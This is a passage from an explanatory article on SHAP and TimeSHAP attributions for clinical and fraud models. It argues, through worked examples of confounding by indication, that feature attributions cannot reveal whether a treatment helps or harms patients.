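However, individual events in the merged group can matter to the prediction even when their total contribution is small. Severe illness on admission might raise the prediction by 0.10, while a drug given a few hours later lowers it by the same amount. The group's contribution could then be close to zero, and TimeSHAP would merge both events without reporting either.

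### From events to single cells

A record with 60 events and 10 features has 600 cells, too many to explain one by one. After pruning, TimeSHAP calculates a contribution for each feature and each event, and selects the features and events whose contributions exceed a second threshold in absolute value. It then gives a separate contribution only to cells where a selected feature meets a selected event.

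Bento and colleagues illustrate this with a record of that size in which pruning has merged the first 53 events. Two events and three features pass the threshold, so the six cells where they intersect receive their own contributions. The remaining cells of each selected event form a group, as do the remaining cells of each selected feature. The pruned events form another group, and all other cells form the last. That makes 6 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 13 inputs instead of 600.

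This assumes that the most important cells lie where important rows and columns meet. That will often be reasonable, but a single dose could have a large effect on the prediction and still be grouped with other cells instead of getting its own score. For example, later doses of the same drug might push the prediction the other way, leaving the drug's overall contribution below the threshold.

### The original test was on bank fraud

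Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on bank account data at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, rather than on medical records. The model used a GRU to detect criminals who had taken over someone else's bank account. The data contained about 20 million events, of which roughly 70% were logins, 20% were transactions and 10% were changes to account settings and similar activity.

The TimeSHAP paper studied pruning by running TimeSHAP ten times at each tolerance on 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud. It measured variation across runs with the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by their mean.

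| Tolerance | Average events to explain | Sequences short enough for exact calculation | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 182.1 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 32.9 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 19.7 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Without pruning, the median sequence had so many coalitions that a sample of 32,000 covered almost none of them. Pruning at 0.025 made the results much more stable, but the relative standard deviation was still 0.98, so the variation between runs was about as large as the average contribution. For a long hospital stay, it is worth running TimeSHAP several times before relying on its ranking of events.

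On average, the latest event contributed 41% of the model's score and earlier events contributed the other 59%. In one account with 286 events, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84. An event four steps earlier contributed 0.48, and the transaction just before the latest one contributed 0.24. Someone had changed the account's settings, logged in and started moving money, so the account's record already contained enough evidence of fraud before the latest transaction. A method that explained only the latest input would have missed the contribution of these earlier events.

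These results support using TimeSHAP to find out what a model relies on. Fraud analysts recognised the pattern of events as typical of stolen accounts. TimeSHAP also gave the customer's age a surprisingly large contribution, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often. But the 41% is a share of the model's score, and the test did not examine whether preventing an event would have prevented a fraud. There is also no reason to expect the same percentage in a hospital, where the events, the time between them and the model would all be different.

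### What does "off" mean for a treatment?

If patients received a drug in 30% of hours, TimeSHAP's average background contains 0.3 of a dose in every hour, rather than the zero that withholding the drug would give. This difference affects the contributions for both treated and untreated patients.

Suppose a model lowers the predicted risk by 0.02 for each hour on the drug and responds to the drug in no other way. Over a ten-hour record, the background contains the equivalent of three hours of treatment, so the contributions are as follows:

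| Hours on the drug | TimeSHAP contribution of the drug | Prediction compared with a record showing no drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 10 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

The drug contributes +0.06 to the predicted risk of a patient who never received it, because switching the drug "off" replaces that patient's record with the average, 0.3 of a dose every hour. For a patient who received the drug for three hours, the contribution is zero because that is an average amount of treatment, even though the model predicts a lower risk for that patient than it would if the record showed no drug at all.

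A further problem is that a nonlinear model's response to a drug value of 0.3 may be arbitrary, because the training data record the drug only as 0 or 1. Suppose a network lowers its predicted risk by 0.10 only when the drug's value in the latest hour is above 0.5. Marginal SHAP would fill in that hour with values from real patients, 30% of whom received the drug, so the average reduction would be 0.03. TimeSHAP would fill in 0.3, so the reduction would be zero.

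Ho and colleagues make a similar objection to fractional values in general, arguing that it makes no sense to halve a variable that records whether a patient had a chest X-ray. An average background gives every yes-or-no input a fractional value. An hour that TimeSHAP has switched off may therefore have values of 1/3 for a sedative, 1/20 for a blood transfusion and 1/10 for an X-ray, along with an average blood pressure.

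Analysts can use a background other than averages, because the user supplies it in the published software, Feedzai's *TimeSHAP*. Setting the drug's row to zero would make "off" mean that the drug is absent from the record, and the contributions in the example would then match the last column of the table. The other rows would still describe a patient who had received the treatment. Papers that report TimeSHAP contributions for treatments should state which background they used, because changing it can change the sign of a contribution even for the same model and patient.

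### Versions for clinical records

Ho and colleagues avoided the fractional dose by changing the data before they trained their model. They used 9,855 stays in the paediatric intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, with 398 inputs for each hour, and converted each record into changes from one hour to the next. Their version of KernelSHAP switches an input off by setting it to zero, which means no change since the previous hour. In the first hour, a zero instead means an average value for a physiological measurement.

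For a drug that doctors have just started, "off" therefore means not starting it this hour, which is a choice doctors could make. But if an infusion has been running at the same rate since yesterday, its input is already zero, so switching that input off changes nothing and its contribution should be zero under the Shapley formula. Ho and colleagues nevertheless report that drugs with unchanged doses could be important contributors, so some of those contributions may come from approximations in the calculation.

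They also warn against taking the treatment contributions at face value. Five antibiotics stood out when they compared children with sepsis to other children. They note that this may reflect how often doctors give antibiotics for sepsis. The comparison used absolute values, so it does not show whether the antibiotics raised or lowered the predicted risk. They add that if doctors give a drug only when withdrawing life support, a model may use it as a sign that the child is about to die.

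*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) explains the latest change in a prediction instead of its level. Kim, Mun and colleagues argue that a 40% risk of sepsis is good news if it was 70% an hour ago and bad news if it was 10%. DeltaSHAP compares the prediction that includes the newest measurements with the prediction that leaves them out, and divides the difference among those measurements. When it leaves out a measurement, it carries the previous value forward, as many hospital models already do with missing data. If the method were applied to a drug, leaving out the newest dose would therefore mean continuing the last recorded dose before it, not stopping the drug.

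DeltaSHAP did well in tests on two intensive-care datasets. In the first, which involved predicting patients' deterioration within 24 hours, removing the quarter of the measurements that DeltaSHAP ranked highest changed the predictions 62% more than removing those chosen by the next best method. But DeltaSHAP did not come first on every measure, and the comparison did not include TimeSHAP. The test removed measurements by carrying earlier values forward, which probably favoured DeltaSHAP because it calculates contributions in the same way. The inputs were vital signs and laboratory results, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would handle treatments.

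Hospital stays also vary in length. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to a model that predicts each day whether an intensive-care patient has acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. The data cover 3,502 patients in a Spanish hospital, 548 of whom had a positive culture. The adapted method, IT-SHAP, explains each day's prediction using only that day and the days before it, and uses a mask to mark which entries exist. The inputs include the patient's own antibiotics and the treatments of other patients in the unit at the same time. IT-SHAP keeps TimeSHAP's background matrix, which usually contains averages, so switching off a day still replaces its antibiotic values with fractions.

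Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022), in *WindowSHAP*, question whether the oldest events matter least. They suggest dividing each variable's history into windows and giving each window one contribution. The windows can have a fixed length or slide along the record, or the method can start with one long window and keep halving any window whose contribution is large. For a brain injury model with 62 variables and 120 hours of data, using ten-hour windows reduced computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP.

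This criticism of TimeSHAP is partly right. TimeSHAP does check that the older events contribute little before it merges them. But if a treatment on the first day matters a great deal, the older group will usually stay above the tolerance wherever the split falls, and pruning will save almost no computation. WindowSHAP can merge an unimportant stretch in the middle of the record and keep the first day separate.

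In tests on three models, WindowSHAP mostly matched or beat TimeSHAP and KernelSHAP at finding inputs that the models needed for accurate predictions. To report a contribution for each hour, though, it divides a window's contribution equally among its hours. If a patient received a single dose in a ten-hour window, the hour of the dose would get the same credit as each of the other nine. None of the three models used treatments as inputs, so the tests could not measure how much this distorts the credit given to treatments.

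Researchers have also begun to extend these methods to survival models, which estimate how a patient's risk develops over time. *DynSurvX* (2026) assigns a contribution to each variable's whole history, then divides the history into intervals. *DynSHAP* (2026) handles measurements taken at irregular times and tries to account for their dependence on one another. In simulated data, accounting for this dependence helped recover the relevant features for one of two advanced models but not for the other.

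### A trauma model with treatments among its inputs

Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, trained a model on 7,667 Danish patients to predict death within 30 days of an injury, and tested it on 1,829 more recent patients. The model updates its prediction as ambulance and hospital staff record new information, and it distinguishes very well between patients who die and patients who survive. They explained the model with SHAP's GradientExplainer, using 1,000 training patients as the background, and calculated a separate contribution in each period for each category of hospital event or medication, such as opioids or diuretics.

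Twelve hours after first contact, opioids had an average absolute contribution of 0.056 per recorded use and infusion fluids 0.054. The patient's level of consciousness, one of the most important signs after an injury, averaged 0.029. The contribution of drugs for the heart and circulation peaked at three days, and that of drugs that help stop bleeding peaked at seven.

Absolute contributions do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, so they cannot show that opioids and fluids have similar effects on survival. Over the whole stay, patients who died had fewer opioid prescriptions on average than survivors (9.4 compared with 13.1) but more infusions (7.9 compared with 4.2). These counts are not evidence of benefit or harm either, partly because patients who died had shorter stays and so less time to receive treatment.

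Millarch and colleagues took one precaution against the problem that Ho and colleagues describe with end-of-life drugs. They removed the end of each record for patients who died, so that the model could not learn from the last signs of dying or the withdrawal of treatment. They cut 10% from stays of up to six hours, 5% from stays of up to three days and 2% from longer ones. For a patient who died after ten days, that removes just under five hours. Doctors may have decided to stop active treatment well before then, in which case the change in medication would still be in the data.

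### Failures in critical care

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) tested 14 explanation methods, including GradientSHAP but not TimeSHAP, on a model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes. A seven-day record contained 231 features at 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 cells, and each prediction could have its own set of contribution scores for all of them.

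One comparison of attribution methods covered two patients, each at two consecutive time steps during circulatory failure. The maps from GradientSHAP and several other methods changed considerably between steps, although five minutes is little time for such a patient's condition to change. The gradient and SHAP-based methods also gave most of the credit to the current step and almost none to earlier ones. Some methods that remove or shuffle inputs gave credit to measurements taken after the prediction, which could not have influenced it.

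Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn which cells to hide and favour explanations that change smoothly over time. These produced steadier maps, with large contributions shortly before the failures began. However, smoother maps are not necessarily more faithful, because if the model reacts sharply to a new laboratory result, an accurate explanation should change sharply too. The nearly empty maps are also hard to interpret, because the model may have relied mainly on current measurements or the methods may have missed its use of older ones. The study covers only two patients and has no known correct answer to compare the maps with, so it shows that these problems can occur but not how common they are.

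In this dataset, the definition of circulatory failure requires high blood lactate together with either low blood pressure or the use of a vasoactive drug, which doctors give to support the circulation. The model's inputs also included treatments. A vasoactive drug could therefore receive a large attribution partly because its use helps to define the outcome, regardless of its effect on the patient.

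## SHAP changes the model's inputs, so why is that not an intervention on the patient?

Marginal SHAP changes some of the model's inputs, leaves the others alone and reruns the model to see how far the prediction moves. This resembles an experiment, but it doesn't change the treatment any patient received. Suppose that changing the treatment entry from 0 to 1 lowers the predicted risk of death in every record. That shows how the prediction depends on the entry, not whether the treatment has an effect on patients. It can seem to show both because scientists often identify causes by changing one thing at a time.

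Changing the model's inputs affects its output, not the patient. The cohort's model predicts a risk of 0.50 for a severe patient without treatment, and 0.40 if someone edits the record to say that the patient was treated. An analyst could run a flawless randomised trial by tossing a coin to decide which of thousands of records to edit, but it would measure how the edits change the model's predictions, not how treatment changes patients' outcomes. The same edit also lowers the predicted risk for the 130 untreated patients in the cohort who have already died.

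An explanation of a model's prediction is easily mistaken for an explanation of the patient's condition. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research group on healthcare AI, gives the example of a system that flags a patient as being at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading contribution. The explanation shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading. A clinician will be tempted to conclude that sepsis made the patient's blood pressure drop, which may be true but is not something the explanation shows. In the article's other example, a model correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous by relying on the patient's eyeball, which caused the classification but not the tumour.

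### The patient and the record

Janzing and colleagues, who argue for marginal SHAP, avoid this confusion by separating a person's real features from the numbers that go into the algorithm. For a treatment, that gives two separate paths:

- real treatment → treatment entry in the record → predicted risk
- real treatment → death

When SHAP overwrites the treatment entry, it cuts the arrow from the real treatment to the entry and leaves the second path unchanged. The predicted risk can affect the patient only if staff act on it, and any effect then comes from their actions.

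Janzing and colleagues express the effect of overwriting inputs with Pearl's do-operator. If Ŷ stands for the model's output, and K for the inputs that SHAP sets to the patient's own values, then

E[Ŷ | do(inputs in K = xₖ)] = E[f(xₖ, Xᵣ)]

The right-hand side is the value that marginal SHAP gives to the coalition K. The formula is a causal statement about a computer program. Janzing and colleagues add in a footnote that the outcome in their formula is the system's output, not a property of the external world. The only causal knowledge they need is that the inputs cause the output. The condition the model predicts may even cause the model's inputs, as when a model detects sepsis from the low blood pressure that sepsis produces.

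The formula therefore holds whether the drug saves patients, kills them or does nothing, so calculating it cannot show which effect the drug has.

Sometimes people want to know what changes the model's output. In the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, changing the inputs that marginal SHAP ranked highest greatly reduced the predicted risk of default. This matters to an applicant whose bank relies on such a model, because a lower prediction could secure the loan even if the applicant's real chance of repaying stayed the same. But a patient benefits from a lower predicted risk of death only if the real risk also falls.

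### Why the label "interventional" misleads

The documentation for SHAP's tree explainer calls its marginal option "interventional" and says it handles dependence between inputs "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", citing Janzing and colleagues. A clinical researcher who reads this could easily think that the option turns an attribution into an estimate of a treatment effect.

The name "interventional" came after the method, which Lundberg and Lee's paper justified as a computational shortcut. In the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*, Lundberg points out that causal inference offers a different reason for breaking the dependence between inputs, and describes SHAP's default at the time as "interventional (causal)". The calculation stayed the same, and the causal argument for it concerned a program's inputs and output.

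*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers coined the term "interventional" for explanations of the algorithm that ignore causal relationships between features in the real world. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) says the term would also be accurate for real features if the causal diagram had no arrows between the inputs, so that changing one never changed another.

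The cohort's diagram has such an arrow, from severity to treatment. Marginal SHAP does not account for it, which is why its value for severity alone was 0.45. If something really made every patient severely ill, doctors would treat 80% of them, and the average prediction would be 0.42.

Setting treatment instead gives 0.25, which matches the real risk if everyone were treated. The match depends on the model including severity and on treatment not changing it. If severity is missing from the records, the same "interventional" option gives 0.34.

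Flaxman and colleagues also compared three versions of SHAP on simulated data with known effects: path-dependent TreeSHAP, interventional TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP. The results were similar, with correlations within 0.09 of one another. The simulated tables included several decoy columns that had no effect on the outcome, but one of them leaked information about it. All three versions, including interventional TreeSHAP, mistakenly gave that column the highest score of any decoy.

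### The argument in four steps

The difficulty goes deeper than a badly chosen name:

1. An explanation method computes an attribution from the fitted model and the distribution of its inputs.
2. Both of these come from observational data.
3. Different causal structures can produce identical observational data.
4. Therefore, no attribution computed from the model and the data alone can tell those structures apart.

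The first step follows from how SHAP defines its coalition values, which use only the model f and the background. TimeSHAP similarly uses the model and an average record. As for the second step, developers also choose a training algorithm and its settings, but these choices add no information about why some patients received treatment and others did not.

One pair of examples is enough to prove the third step. Suppose a hospital records only whether each of its 1,000 patients received the treatment and whether they died. That hospital could exist in either of the following two worlds.

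In **world A**, staff toss a coin to decide who gets the treatment. The treatment raises the risk of death from 26% to 34%.

In **World B**, the invented cohort, doctors treat mostly severely ill patients, and nobody records severity. The treatment lowers every patient's risk by 10 percentage points.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 500 treated patients | 170 (34%) | 170 (34%) |
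| Deaths among 500 untreated patients | 130 (26%) | 130 (26%) |
| Risk if everyone were treated | 34% | 25% |
| Risk if nobody were treated | 26% | 35% |
| Treatment effect | +8 points | −10 points |

The hospital's records contain only the first two rows, which are the same in both worlds. The best possible model is therefore also the same:

f = 0.26 + 0.08 × treated

The average prediction is 0.30, so a treated patient's prediction of 0.34 is 0.04 above average. Treatment is the only input, so SHAP attributes the whole +0.04 to it. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same value here because there are no other inputs to fill in.

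The attribution of +0.04 has the right sign in world A, where it is half the size of the effect, but the wrong sign in world B. If the hospital stopped using the treatment because of this attribution, deaths per 1,000 patients would fall from 300 to 260 in world A and rise from 300 to 350 in world B. The treatment came before the deaths in both worlds, so the order of events would not help tell them apart.

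### How general is the problem?

*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) calls two causal models observationally equivalent if they imply the same observational data, and interventionally equivalent if they also predict the same effects of interventions. Worlds A and B are only observationally equivalent, so no observational record of treatment and death could refute one without also refuting the other.

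*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that every causal model in the broad class it considers belongs to such a pair. For each one, another model produces the same observational data but implies a different effect for some intervention.

One of their examples shows that even a zero attribution is ambiguous. Half the patients receive a treatment, and half of both the treated and untreated patients recover. A model trained on these records predicts a 50% chance of recovery for everyone, so treatment contributes nothing to any prediction. One explanation is that the treatment does nothing. Another is that a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment but never get it in ordinary care. In that case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

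In another of their examples, a harmful drug looks helpful. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have, so most of the patients who take it are resistant. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did. So we can't correct the problem by assuming that treatments always look worse than they are.

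The same ambiguity affects relationships between inputs. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that share the same distribution of two inputs, using a model that relies on only one of those inputs. In one structure the inputs influence each other, and in another a hidden factor causes both. Marginal SHAP gives the unused input no credit in any of the four structures, while conditional SHAP gives it the same share of credit in all of them.

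Analysts can still learn about treatment effects from observational data by adding assumptions about how the data arose, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem is not a general impossibility result. Anyone who knew that the hospital's staff had tossed a coin to decide who was treated could read the +8 points as the treatment effect. But that knowledge has to come from outside the table, and SHAP has no step for using it.

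### Would more patients, a better model or a better explainer help?

More patients would make the estimates more precise. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from about 2 to 14 percentage points. With a million patients and the same death rates, it narrows to about 7.8 to 8.2. In world B the true effect is −10 points, so the larger study would make its readers more confident of the wrong answer. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove more generally that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of causal models, meaning one that is negligibly small in a topological sense.

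In this example, 34% and 26% are already the true death rates for the two groups, so a deep neural network trained on the same two columns could at best learn the same two numbers. The model would be equally accurate in both worlds on any test that compares its predictions with recorded deaths.

Developers could make predictions more accurate by recording more about each patient, and a measure of severity would distinguish these two worlds. But that would require new data, and another unrecorded cause could produce a different pair of worlds that both match the expanded table.

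A better explanation method faces the same limit if it uses the same data and model. Martin and Haufe note that observations alone do not generally reveal what causes what. Any method given identical data and an identical model in the two worlds must give the same answer in both, apart from random variation between runs, and that answer cannot be correct in both.

FADO is a useful test of this claim because Flaxman and colleagues designed it to estimate effects instead of explaining predictions. They trained a neural network on simulated datasets with known effects, then had it estimate effects from new observational tables. It did well on many kinds of simulated data. On one kind with linear relationships, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, but on a similar kind with a hidden confounder, the correlation fell to 0.74.

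FADO gets its extra information from the simulations, which contain assumptions about which causal structures are common and what random variation looks like. Some of these assumptions do allow an analyst to infer causes from data. Where the data still fit several structures, Flaxman and colleagues show that the ideal version of their method tends towards an average of the possible effects, weighted by how common each structure was in training. If worlds A and B had been equally common, and no other world fitted the table, the answer would be −1 percentage point (the average of +8 and −10), which is wrong in both worlds.

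They also tried FADO on data from a randomised trial of marketing emails, with the email as one column among several and some decoys added. The trial had found an effect of +0.22 on their standardised scale. FADO's estimate was −0.01 for the email and +1.03 for a column that leaked the outcome but had no effect. SHAP ranked the leaking column first too. One dataset is little evidence of how often FADO fails, but it shows that a method designed to estimate the right quantity can still miss a real effect.

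### A simulation published with SHAP itself

The two worlds have only one input. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives a larger example, a simulated company that wants to keep its subscribers. The article is part of SHAP's documentation, and Lundberg co-wrote it.

A simulation used equations to determine which of 10,000 imaginary customers renewed a subscription. The model received eight features: the customer's discount, advertising spending, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the company, sales calls and the state of the regional economy. It did not receive two other variables that influenced renewal: how much the customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer encountered.

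Dillon and colleagues trained a model with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, and explained it with SHAP. They could also do something that is impossible with ordinary records. Because they had written the equations, they could fix a feature at a chosen value for every customer, run the whole simulation again and see how many renewed. This was an intervention on the simulated customers, whereas SHAP intervened only on the model's inputs. The two gave quite different answers:

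| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts go with lower predictions | Small increase |
| Advertising spending | More spending goes with higher predictions | None |
| Bugs reported | More reports go with higher predictions | None |
| Economy | A stronger economy goes with higher predictions | Increase |

Discount, advertising and bug reports were also the three most important features in SHAP's bar chart, so a manager who used the chart to decide what to change would have started with the features on which SHAP was most misleading.

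The sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed less interested in the product, much as doctors give more treatment to patients who seem more likely to die. Those customers often left anyway, so a large discount became a sign that a customer would leave. Bug reports became a sign that a customer would renew, because customers who needed the product were more likely to renew and also used it more, ran into more bugs and were more likely to report them. Reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal slightly less likely.

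The data did not include product need, so SHAP could not have separated its influence from that of the discount. The example supplied no background data, in which case the software uses its path-dependent option. Switching to the "interventional" option would not have helped, because neither option can account for an unmeasured variable.

The SHAP values made advertising look effective even though it had no effect on renewal and both of the features that drove it were in the data. The company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had a recent upgrade, and both of these increased renewal. Because XGBoost favours simple models, it relied partly on advertising spending, which summarised both causes in one column. The SHAP values correctly reflected this reliance. Double machine learning, a method designed to estimate effects, found no evidence that advertising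 worked after adjusting for the other recorded features, but it still gave discounts a large negative effect because product need was missing from the data.

Sales calls increased renewal, but SHAP understated the effect. Part of the effect came through the customer's interactions with the company, which were a separate input, so SHAP gave them much of the credit.

Dillon and colleagues single out the economy as the feature that the model got right. The simulation drew its value at random for each customer, independently of the other features, both recorded and hidden. The economy was therefore like the treatment in world A, where a coin toss ensured that treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike. In ordinary care, treatment is rarely independent of a patient's other features, because doctors usually have a reason for choosing it.

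The simulation shows that some errors are much easier to notice than others, but it cannot show how often real attributions mislead, because Dillon and colleagues chose the equations to illustrate the problem. The result for bug reports prompted questions because it implied, implausibly, that adding bugs to a product would help keep its customers. The result for advertising looked sensible, and Dillon and colleagues remark that a company could easily have acted on it and learned of the mistake only after spending the money. A hospital would face the same risk with a chart that seemed to confirm what its doctors already believed about a drug.

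## How does confounding by indication make a helpful treatment look harmful?

Doctors tend to give strong treatments to the patients they are most worried about, and they are often right to worry. A drug that saves some of these patients will still appear mostly in the records of people who were likely to die. A model trained on those records learns that the drug is a bad sign. This happens in five steps:

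1. Severe illness leads doctors to give the treatment.
2. Severe illness also raises the risk of death.
3. The record captures only part of what the doctors knew about the patient's condition.
4. The model uses the treatment as a clue to the missing part.
5. The attribution displays that use as a contribution to the patient's risk.

The third step makes the treatment look harmful. If the record described severity completely, the model could compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. But staff notice a patient's colour, confusion or struggle for breath, and may write down none of it. The decision to treat then gives the model information about severity that is missing from the rest of the record. Training rewards accurate predictions, so a good model will use this information.

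In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a patient whose record illustrates the last two steps. They trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and it gave this patient a probability of about 93%. The six inputs that raised the prediction most were all drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. Caruana and colleagues write that these six tripled the odds of readmission (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning), but the scores they print imply a factor of about 4.7.

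An anti-nausea drug is unlikely to cause a readmission to hospital. Caruana and colleagues infer that the patient's cancer was not responding well and that doctors were treating it aggressively. They did not use SHAP, because their model is a sum of separate terms whose contributions anyone can read directly. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so marginal SHAP would give an input the same score as its term does on the model's own scale, unless the input also appears in a term that combines two inputs.

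A doctor's decision not to act can also be a sign of how sick a patient is. In the same paper's model of death from pneumonia, the predicted risk was lower for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that rises with kidney damage. Doctors probably saw no need to order the test for patients who looked well, and skipping it did not itself protect them.

### A severity marker that is right 80% of the time

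In the invented cohort, treatment lowers the predicted risk by 10 percentage points if the model includes severity, and raises it by 8 if severity is wholly hidden. Real records usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose the hospital records a marker of severity that is right for 80% of patients, whatever their treatment. It is high for 80% of severe patients and for 20% of mild ones:

| Group | Marker high | Marker low |
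|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 320 patients, 128 deaths | 80 patients, 32 deaths |
| Severe, untreated | 80 patients, 40 deaths | 20 patients, 10 deaths |
| Mild, treated | 20 patients, 2 deaths | 80 patients, 8 deaths |
| Mild, untreated | 80 patients, 16 deaths | 320 patients, 64 deaths |

The marker's errors are random, so the death rate in each row is the same on both sides. The model has only the marker and the treatment as inputs, so it cannot separate severe patients from mild ones who share the same marker. Adding those patients together gives the risks it will learn:

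| Inputs | Patients | Severe patients | Deaths | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, treated | 340 | 94% | 130 | 38.2% |
| High, untreated | 160 | 50% | 56 | 35.0% |
| Low, treated | 160 | 50% | 40 | 25.0% |
| Low, untreated | 340 | 6% | 74 | 21.8% |

Treatment appears to add 3.2 percentage points to the risk, whether the marker is high or low. We can write the model as

f = 0.218 + 0.132 × high + 0.032 × treated

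Half of the patients received the treatment, so its marginal SHAP value for a treated patient is 0.032 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.016. The value was −0.05 when severity was fully recorded. The conditional SHAP value, +0.025 for a treated patient with a high marker, also has the wrong sign.

The analyst has adjusted for severity, in the sense that the model compares patients with the same marker. But among patients with a high marker, 94% of the treated are severely ill, compared with 50% of the untreated. Severe illness adds 30 points to a patient's risk in this cohort, so the 44-point difference in the share of severe patients adds 13.2 points to the treated group's risk. The treatment takes off 10, which leaves 3.2. More generally, when a treatment has the same effect on severe and mild patients,

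apparent effect = true effect + (added risk from severe illness) × (difference in the share of severe patients)

where the last term compares treated and untreated patients with the same recorded inputs. Without any marker, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients are severe, so the formula gives −10 + 30 × 0.60 = +8, as before.

We can use the same calculation to see how good the marker would have to be:

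| Accuracy of the marker | Apparent effect of treatment | Marginal SHAP value, treated patient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | +8.0 points | +0.040 |
| 80% | +3.2 points | +0.016 |
| 90% | −1.6 points | −0.008 |
| 95% | −5.2 points | −0.026 |
| 100% | −10.0 points | −0.050 |

The sign becomes correct at an accuracy of about 87%, but even at 95% the treatment appears only about half as effective as it really is. This error could be harder to catch than a wrong sign, because a clinician who expects the drug to help will see a chart showing that it does.

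Random errors in the recorded side effect usually only weaken associations if they are equally common in all groups (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). When the same kind of error affects a confounder, some of the confounding remains after adjustment. In the cohort, enough remains to reverse the sign.

### One woman's blood pressure tablets

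The PREDICT model, developed from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. One of its inputs is whether the person takes medication to lower blood pressure. Van Geloven and colleagues apply the model to a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication, and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 3.5. Her estimated risk is 15%. If the medication entry changes from yes to no and everything else stays the same, the estimated risk falls to 11%.

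Telling her to stop taking the tablets would be a serious mistake. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that people on this medication had health problems that the model does not include, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension. The model does include her current blood pressure, but that is a poor substitute for the diagnosis, since the tablets can bring a hypertensive patient's reading down to a normal 120.

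The fault in this example is in the model, because we compared its predictions for two versions of the same patient without using SHAP. Marginal SHAP averages many comparisons of this kind, so it would very probably give her medication a positive contribution.

Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a model trained only on people who take no medication would again give this woman a risk of about 11%, because those people are relatively healthy. Training only on treated patients causes a similar problem. The paper cites a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over some of the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received it, although 11 stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Those patients may differ, in ways the model does not capture, from the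 ones doctors decided not to connect to the machine.

### Does reaching intensive care sooner cause sepsis?

Confounding by indication can also distort estimates of how the timing of care affects patients. *Indication bias*, a programming tutorial, uses real records from 34,253 intensive-care patients to examine whether a shorter wait for intensive care reduces the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospitals set up rapid-response teams partly to shorten this wait, so one would expect a shorter wait to help.

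If "fast" means arriving within three hours, 5.7% of the fast patients had sepsis, compared with 3.4% of the slow ones. With a 12-hour cutoff the two rates are almost identical, and with a 24-hour cutoff the fast patients have a slightly lower rate, 4.1% compared with 4.6%. The tutorial argues that a real effect would not change sign when the analyst moves the cutoff. That is a little too strong, since very short and very long waits could both be harmful in principle. But it seems more likely that staff rushed patients who already looked septic than that arriving sooner caused sepsis.

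The tutorial then adjusts for nine patient characteristics, including age, heart rate, temperature and white blood cell count. It uses them to estimate how likely each patient was to be in the fast group, and gives more weight to patients whose group was unexpected. With the three-hour cutoff, this reduces the difference only from 2.24 to 1.83 percentage points, because the nine characteristics account for a fairly small part of why staff treated some patients faster.

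A flexible prediction model shows a similar pattern. After adjustment, the risk for patients with very long waits drops noticeably, but the risk for those admitted immediately hardly changes. A logistic regression does not show the high risk for immediate admissions at all, only a slow rise in risk with delay.

The tutorial computes these curves with partial dependence, not SHAP. It sets the delay to the same value for every patient, leaves their other inputs unchanged and averages the predictions. Marginal SHAP calculates this average for the coalition that contains only the delay, so its attributions would partly depend on the same curve. These are real patients, so nobody knows the true effect of the delay or how much of the remaining 1.83 points is confounding.

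### How good does the adjustment have to be?

Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, simulated thousands of patients whose risks of death resembled those of people on mechanical ventilation in US veterans' hospitals. They chose the treatment's true effect, so that they could compare estimates with it, and made sicker patients more likely to receive the treatment. They then analysed the results with logistic regression, as many medical studies do, and did not use SHAP.

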